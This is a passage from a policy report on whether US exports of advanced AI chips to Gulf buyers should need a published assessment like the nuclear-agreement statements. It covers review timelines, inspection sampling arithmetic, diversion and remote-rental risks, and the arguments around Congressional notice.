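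Intelligence might add information to an assessment that an exporter would be unlikely to find by checking company registers. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported in October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded.

The alternative assessment in the Senate text covers only American leadership in AI, including market share. An annex for a Gulf sale would need to address the buyer, its owners and its customers, and state how confident the agencies were. The agencies might resist judging a named company in a document that hundreds of people in Congress could read. A shorter secret annex for most readers and a more restricted one covering sources, as in the 2010 Russia package, would reduce that problem.

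### What the public could read

The published part, equivalent to the public nuclear agreement and statement, would contain the government guarantees, the total computing power, the names of the main buyers, and a finding on each criterion, with reasons. Prices, customer lists and the layout of security systems could stay in the annex.

Congress would have to write an exception to the confidentiality clause in the Export Control Reform Act, or require the Commerce Secretary to use the existing power to release information in the national interest. Companies would object that rivals could infer their plans, especially where one buyer accounts for a country's whole allocation. But Commerce has already announced the buyers and quantities in the Gulf deals, and Mast published the same details for sales to China. An assessment would also disclose the conditions and the reasoning, which are less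 commercially sensitive.

### How long Congress would have

The nuclear review lasts 90 days of continuous session, which for the Saudi agreement meant 112 calendar days. The Senate chip text sets a review of 30 calendar days, rising to 60 for submissions between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is usually away. Calendar days are simpler to count, and the review does not start again when a Congress ends. But the April text has no special procedure for a vote to block a licence, so the 30 days give members time to object but no means of stopping the sale.

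A long review is a bigger problem for chip deals than for reactor deals. A nuclear plant can take a decade to build, whereas Nvidia was already selling the successor to its Blackwell chips in 2026. Even so, officials could have written an assessment in the six months between the UAE framework of May 2025 and the approvals that November. A single review of the whole framework, with no further delay for individual shipments, would resemble the nuclear system.

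### Reassessment after delivery

Under the nuclear law, few later arrangements need a new proliferation assessment statement. Chip deals need more frequent review, because an operator can change customers without buying anything new. The November rule partly addresses this by requiring a licence for some changes of use.

That rule depends on the operator coming forward. A published reassessment each year, or after a change of ownership, a large expansion or a security breach, would give officials a regular reason to check. The Senate text offers a model, as it would require trusted American companies to provide an annual audit or attestation. An outside audit would be worth more than an attestation, in which the company vouches for itself.

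A reassessment is useful only if the United States can act on a bad result. It cannot easily remove installed chips, but it can refuse to approve new ones. BIS is already threatening "future export restrictions" against data centres that keep serving Chinese companies above the limit without a licence. The threat is strongest while the buyer is still expanding, so it would make sense to release a large order in stages and reassess before each one.

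### Five risks and the evidence for them

Beyond the criteria, a judgement of adequacy has to estimate what might go wrong, and the quality of the evidence differs greatly between risks.

Physical diversion is the easiest to investigate because each chip has a serial number and a location. Useful evidence includes shipping records, site visits and prosecutions. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties.

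Location data may soon improve. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to run software that can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Electricity use is another check, because a data centre that has lost many chips should draw less power. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

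Barred users can use chips remotely without moving them, so the evidence is mainly the operator's own records of its customers' identities, ownership, contracts and payments. Records from before the November rule may be thin, because operators had less reason to trace who owned their customers when BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export. Trade figures can give only a rough warning, since they don't identify who used the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced chips while Chinese demand fell, according to the National Law Review.

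Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training, and the owner may not notice because the original remains in place. A large data centre abroad may hold the weights of valuable American models, so its computer security matters as much as its physical security. An assessment could evaluate that computer security using penetration tests, staff vetting records and incident reports. The January rule on sales to China required applicants to certify that customers had "sufficient" security procedures, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). In November BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's separate export classification for model weights. A chip-export assessment is therefore one of the few places where the government might examine this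 risk before a sale.

To assess the risk of military or surveillance use, officials can check buyers and their customers against the Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Finding no match proves little, because a company can be absent from both lists and still have ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers. Lau and colleagues report that the New York Times found such ties at some of the roughly two dozen Chinese companies approved to buy or assemble H200 systems. Contracts with the partner country's own army or police would be easier to find, but whether they matter depends on which uses the agreement prohibits.

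The partner's ties to China, such as investment, telecommunications equipment and joint research, are often lawful and public. Almost every Gulf economy has some, so an assessment that only counted them would weigh against almost every deal there. It should determine whether a particular tie gives a Chinese organisation control over a buyer, access to its buildings or networks, or legal power over its staff. The Senate text takes this approach by requiring BIS to explain how licence conditions address laws that compel companies to help security agencies.

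### An illustrative sale of 100,000 chips

Suppose a data centre receives 100,000 chips, and a year later inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random from the shipping list and try to find those chips. They have to sample from the list because a sample taken from the racks could never include a missing chip.

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips (1%) are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. Each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If only 100 chips (0.1%) are missing, the chance of detection falls to about 26%, and the inspectors would need to check about 2,950 chips to restore it to 95%.

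The result depends on inspectors choosing chips at random. Suppose the chips are in racks of 72 and the missing ones left as whole racks. If inspectors save time by checking four complete racks, they examine almost as many chips but have only about a 4% chance of finding any missing. Some absent chips will be away for repair rather than diverted, so inspectors would also need the repair records.

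The number of missing chips matters because of what they can do. The Vanguard USA's figures imply that an H100 or H200 has a total processing performance of about 16,000. Dividing by 16, the number of bits in a format commonly used for training, gives 1,000 trillion, or 10^15, operations a second. Assume that the chips average 35% of that speed, and that the thief wants to complete a training run of 2×10^25 operations, roughly the size that outside researchers estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023:

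- 1,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5×10^17 operations a second
- 2×10^25 ÷ 3.5×10^17 = about 57 million seconds, or 660 days

That figure is out of date for the Gulf sales, which involve faster chips. The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 chips of each type.

| Chip | Operations a second | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1×10^15 | 660 days |
| Slowest chip above the April Senate text's main speed limit for sales to China (performance of 21,000) | 1.3×10^15 | 500 days |
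| Blackwell generation, including the GB300 (assumed speed) | 2.5×10^15 | 265 days |

A thief who wanted to finish the training run sooner would need more chips, so the theft would be easier to detect. Finishing in 90 days would take about 3,000 Blackwell chips, or 3% of the delivery, and 300 random checks would almost certainly reveal the loss. A theft of 100 chips would be much harder to detect, but the run would take more than seven years. Random checks therefore work best against the thefts that matter most for training. They are less reassuring if the thief already has stolen model weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

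Inspectors can also test location software. If they compare 300 of its reported positions with the actual chips, they have the same 95% chance of finding a false location when the software misreports 1% of the chips.

These calculations cannot account for remote use. If a barred company rents 10,000 of the Blackwell chips, it can complete the same training run in under four weeks and stop using them before the annual inspection. Inspectors could then check all 100,000 serial numbers and find nothing wrong, because every chip will be in its rack.

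Rentals on that scale now need a licence. Chinese companies can still use about 750 H100s in one data centre without a licence, but the run would take about 880 days on that many chips. A company could also rent below the limit at several unlinked sites, though it would struggle to train one model across them.

Inspectors could sample customer contracts instead of chips, but the same percentages would not apply. An inspector who looks for a missing chip can see that it is gone, but one who reads a contract may not detect that a barred company is renting through an intermediary whose papers are in order.

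## Arguments for and against requiring one

Inspectors cannot easily detect when a barred company rents chips, so any assessment of a large chip deal would include at least one judgement that is very hard to check. Supporters would want officials to write down that judgement before the sale. Opponents doubt that the document would justify delaying the sale.

Most of the public debate in 2025 and 2026 was about the AI OVERWATCH Act and sales to China. The same arguments apply to a sale in the Gulf, though some carry less weight there.

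### A published assessment

None of the chip bills in the defence package would require a published assessment, and the idea has no obvious sponsor. Mast comes closest in practice, because he released the China licence documents in November 2026, but he was publishing details of sales he opposed, and his own bill would send the government's analysis only to committees.

Some senators have argued for openness in more general terms. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Warren thanked the chairman, Tim Scott, for holding it in public and asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security. Scott asked whether companies with such sensitive technology could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

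The best argument for publishing the conditions of a chip licence is that the exporter, the buyer and several government departments already know them. Publication would mostly inform people with no stake in the sale, including analysts who might spot a weak condition.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China shows what those analysts can do with a published text. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes two critiques that had appeared by early March:

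- Janet Egan and James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, found "significant verification challenges" in the promises that the rule requires. A buyer can move chips once they are in China, and the likeliest buyers have documented ties to the military.
- Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that no policy on chip sales to China could be permissive, enforceable and protective of US security at the same time. He would ban the sales altogether.

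Nobody outside government could have written either critique about the approvals for G42 and Humain, because Commerce did not publish their conditions.

### Notice to Congress in confidence

When Mast introduced his bill in December 2025, he said Congress should oversee chip sales to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025)). FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group linked to FDD, endorsed the bill for the same reason. Banks and Warren lead the Senate version.

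Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President must notify Congress 30 days before approving a major arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other allies. Congress can then pass a joint resolution to block the sale. Khawam counts about 300 such resolutions over 50 years, none of which stopped a sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* adds that Congress can pass a law to block or change a sale at any time before delivery.

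Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks the more important work happens before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees informally, usually 20 to 40 days ahead, and their staff ask for classified briefings and look into the end users. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally waits to send the formal notice until the two sides have settled the concern. The administration can then change or drop the sale without publicly embarrassing the buyer.

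If this custom had applied to the Gulf deals, committee staff could have asked about Humain's conditions, and whether Saudi Arabia had the laws to stop re-exports, before Commerce approved the sale.

Holds are weak because they have no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite a hold. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* also points to the President's emergency authority, which the first Trump administration used for Saudi arms sales in 2019. Khawam doubts that the same habits would develop for chips, because the bill would constrain an administration that opposes its purpose.

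The arms-sales model is also less confidential than this position implies. Khawam credits the formal notices with bringing decisions into public view, where journalists and campaigners can argue about them. The April Senate text would copy the waiting period without requiring publication, leaving out one of the things that make the arms-sales procedure useful.

### Relying on the licences

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the licensing system in February 2026, telling Congress that Nvidia "must live with" detailed terms for its sales to China. An assessment of a whole country would be vaguer than a licence review, which looks at a particular buyer, quantity and set of conditions. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lets Commerce inspect before it issues a licence and after the goods arrive.

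Congress also receives more information about export controls than critics sometimes suggest. Committee leaders can request licence files. The President must notify two committees in advance of proposed changes to the export regulations and explain the reasons for them. Since 2025, BIS has had to send Congress an annual report on inspections and certain licence applications, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

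None of this fits a large Gulf sale very well. The annual report covers applications involving companies that are on one of two restricted lists and located in a country under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Troutman. The duty to explain new regulations would apply to the UAE rule of July 2026 but not to the approvals for Humain or Qatar, which did not change the regulations. A committee can request a file only if it knows that it exists.

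The China files also raise doubts about how well the reviews work. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a reposted news article, names two of them, Maginfra and New Matrix. Mast called both "fake", and New York Times reporters found empty offices at their addresses. The article does not establish whether BIS approved any sales through them.

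Another criticism of the reviewers is that four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of companies linked to China's military. This criticism is weaker than it first appears, because Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. A dated public assessment would have shown what officials knew about each buyer at the time.

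Some opponents care more about who decides than about how thorough the review is. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), the activist Laura Loomer warned that Democrats could use Mast's bill to "greenlight" sales to China or delay Trump's restrictions. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that said the bill limited the President's authority. Loomer was right that the notice period could cause delay, but a resolution of disapproval can only block a licence, so Congress could not use it to approve a sale. Requiring a published assessment without a vote would take even less power from the President.

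### Losing buyers to Chinese suppliers

Sacks also argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips. In his view, strict controls helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gain market share and cost American companies revenue. His argument concerned sales to China, but it may be stronger for the Gulf. A buyer who expects a long, uncertain wait might sign with a Chinese supplier, and Washington would then have no parts, software or future chips to withhold.

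Khawam accepts part of this, writing that licensing can be complex even for close allies and that the friction could push them towards Chinese alternatives. The AI OVERWATCH Act would reduce the friction for American cloud companies that keep ownership and control of their chips abroad, but it would do less for a buyer like Humain.

The argument is weaker on supply, at least for now. Khawam reports that the January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026, which puts their expected output at about 450,000. Supplying the 300,000 chips approved for Qatar would take two-thirds of that output, even if those chips were no faster than an H200, and Chinese companies are already short of chips. But Chinese production could grow, and a law written during the shortage might outlast it.

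### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Selling a reactor is a closer comparison, because reactors and AI chips both have civilian uses, but the two trades still differ in ways that matter for an assessment.

**Counting and inspection.** IAEA inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Computing has no comparable threshold, and nobody can tell from a chip what its last user did with it. Nvidia does not know where all its chips are. At the December hearing, Huang said that those smuggled into China had come "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

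Nuclear safeguards also have gaps. Inspectors cannot measure what an engineer has learned at an enrichment plant, and without an Additional Protocol they may never find a hidden plant. The State Department still has to write an assessment statement. Weak verification is therefore a reason to expect a less favourable finding for chips, and Congress might want to know that before a sale. But if officials reached the same finding about remote access in every deal, the assessments would soon become routine.

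**Private trade.** A government signs a nuclear agreement, and the reactor usually goes to a company that the government owns or closely regulates. Chips pass through server makers, distributors and data-centre operators, and the buyer's government may have promised nothing. This creates a practical problem for the controls but no legal obstacle to an assessment. Private companies also make most American weapons, and Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles in the defence law for fiscal year 1999, moving them from Commerce to State Department control. One assessment per country, based on its government's guarantees, would be closer to the nuclear system than one per buyer.

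Chip companies have a good argument that the nuclear timetable is too slow for them, but a much weaker one against a month's notice. The Saudi nuclear review took 112 calendar days. If a chip generation stays at the front of the market for two years, a review of that length uses up about 15% of that time, and a 30-day notice uses about 4%. If it leads for only one year, the figures double to about 31% and 8%. Assessing a country's total computing power once, while the governments are still negotiating, would cause even less delay.

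A law requiring an assessment need not become outdated as quickly as the chips do. Khawam thinks the arms-sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it sets out a process instead of an outcome, whereas a ban tied to a particular chip speed can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply.

The United States has more than 20 nuclear agreements with individual countries, and years can pass between new ones. Chip licences are more frequent, but the released China records suggest that a few large deals account for most of the chips. Freedom Bunker reports that BIS approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 each. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists six approvals of about 75,000 chips each, which together cover roughly half the total.

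A high threshold would therefore catch most of the volume with a manageable number of assessments, but it could miss orders that fall just below it. Mathur lists BIS approvals of 24,780 Nvidia chips and 75,000 AMD chips for the ride-hailing company Didi. A threshold of 25,000 chips would miss the Nvidia order unless the rule added up a buyer's orders from all suppliers.

### What publication would reveal

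A published assessment could show Chinese companies where controls are weak. If officials wrote that a data centre checked its customers poorly, a barred company would know where to try renting. They could put that kind of detail in the classified annex. A country's general weaknesses are harder to hide, and the State Department has already said publicly that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls.

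Requiring a statement would let buyers learn what terms other buyers had accepted. Gulf governments could then press for equal terms on chips, much as the UAE can under its nuclear agreement. This might push every deal towards the most lenient terms. The requirement would also make it harder for officials to quietly favour one buyer.

The commercial objections apply even to a confidential report. Troutman made them about the 2025 law, which sends licence details only to Congress and includes a confidentiality provision. The firm listed several worries for exporters:

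- A supplier may not know that its products go to restricted users, and may object even if the sale is lawful.
- Banks may look more closely at the exporter.
- The values on an application can mislead a reader who lacks the context.
- Members of Congress or their staff may leak what they receive.

Mast's release in November 2026 shows that disclosure can happen, although he relied on legal authority and did not leak the documents. Troutman also expected some companies to move production or sourcing abroad to escape BIS licensing. That threat is less credible for AI chips, because TSMC already makes most of them in Taiwan and BIS still licenses their export. The other objections are better arguments for keeping prices and supplier names out of the public text than for having no public text.

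### Would officials just justify a decision already taken?

The H200 sales suggest that political pressure might influence the assessments. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell these chips to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its rules the following month. Around that time, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told more than a dozen officials who were writing the export terms that he had met Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast", according to Freedom Bunker. An official drafting an assessment then would have known that it was expected to support the sales.

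Defense officials made a similar complaint to GAO about the Russian nuclear agreement. In such cases, a favourable assessment could do harm, because members of Congress might take it as evidence of a careful review that never happened.

A written justification still has some value because people can check it against later events, as when new intelligence contradicted the nuclear statement on Turkey. Critics can likewise compare BIS's January conditions for chip licences with what later emerged about the buyers. Officials who expect such comparisons may avoid claims they cannot support, or they may write vaguely. Congress could reduce the risk of vagueness by asking for specific findings, such as the number of inspections in the past year, and by letting other departments publish a dissent.

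### Evidence that would change the argument

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had long denied that the company's advanced chips were reaching China illegally, but he told a Senate hearing that he believed computers containing them "are being smuggled". He learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed later resisted Nvidia's attempts to check some of the chips in its data centres, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips.

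The Megaspeed case supports both sides. A seller could not complete its own inspections of a major customer, which is a reason to make a right of inspection a condition of sale. But investigators already suspected Megaspeed in 2024, and Commerce did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. The slowest step was acting on a suspicion, and an assessment written before the sale would not have sped that up.

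There is no reliable count yet of the chips involved in the Megaspeed allegations. The number matters because an assessment with a high threshold can help only if large buyers account for much of the problem.

There is little evidence on delay. Nvidia said that reviewing and licensing its China sales took "more than half a year", but it has an interest in stressing the wait, and the figure may include the time BIS spent writing the new rule. A 30-day notice would add about a sixth to that wait if it began only after the review, but might add nothing if it ran at the same time. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and the licensing terms were only one of the reasons.

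Beijing also discouraged purchases. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in 2025, China told its companies not to buy it. When Trump approved the H200, China told its large technology companies to pause their orders. Chinese buyers held back because their government told them to, even as American controls were loosening, which does not support the claim that slow licences drove them away. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

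China is a poor test of Sacks's argument, because its government wants to replace American chips whatever the licensing rules are. A Gulf or Southeast Asian data centre that signed with Huawei after waiting for an American licence would be much better evidence for it.

| Evidence | Would support an assessment | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, with numbers | Most came through large data centres | Most came through small resellers, below any practical threshold |
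| Licence processing times | Large deals already take months, so officials could write the assessment in the meantime | Large deals clear in weeks, and a review would double the wait |
| Buyers' choices | Gulf buyers keep waiting for American chips | Gulf buyers sign with Chinese suppliers while they wait |

BIS holds much of the information on processing times and could publish averages by country without naming any company. GAO could collect it too, since it has access to the licence files, but it can legally share confidential details only with Congress.
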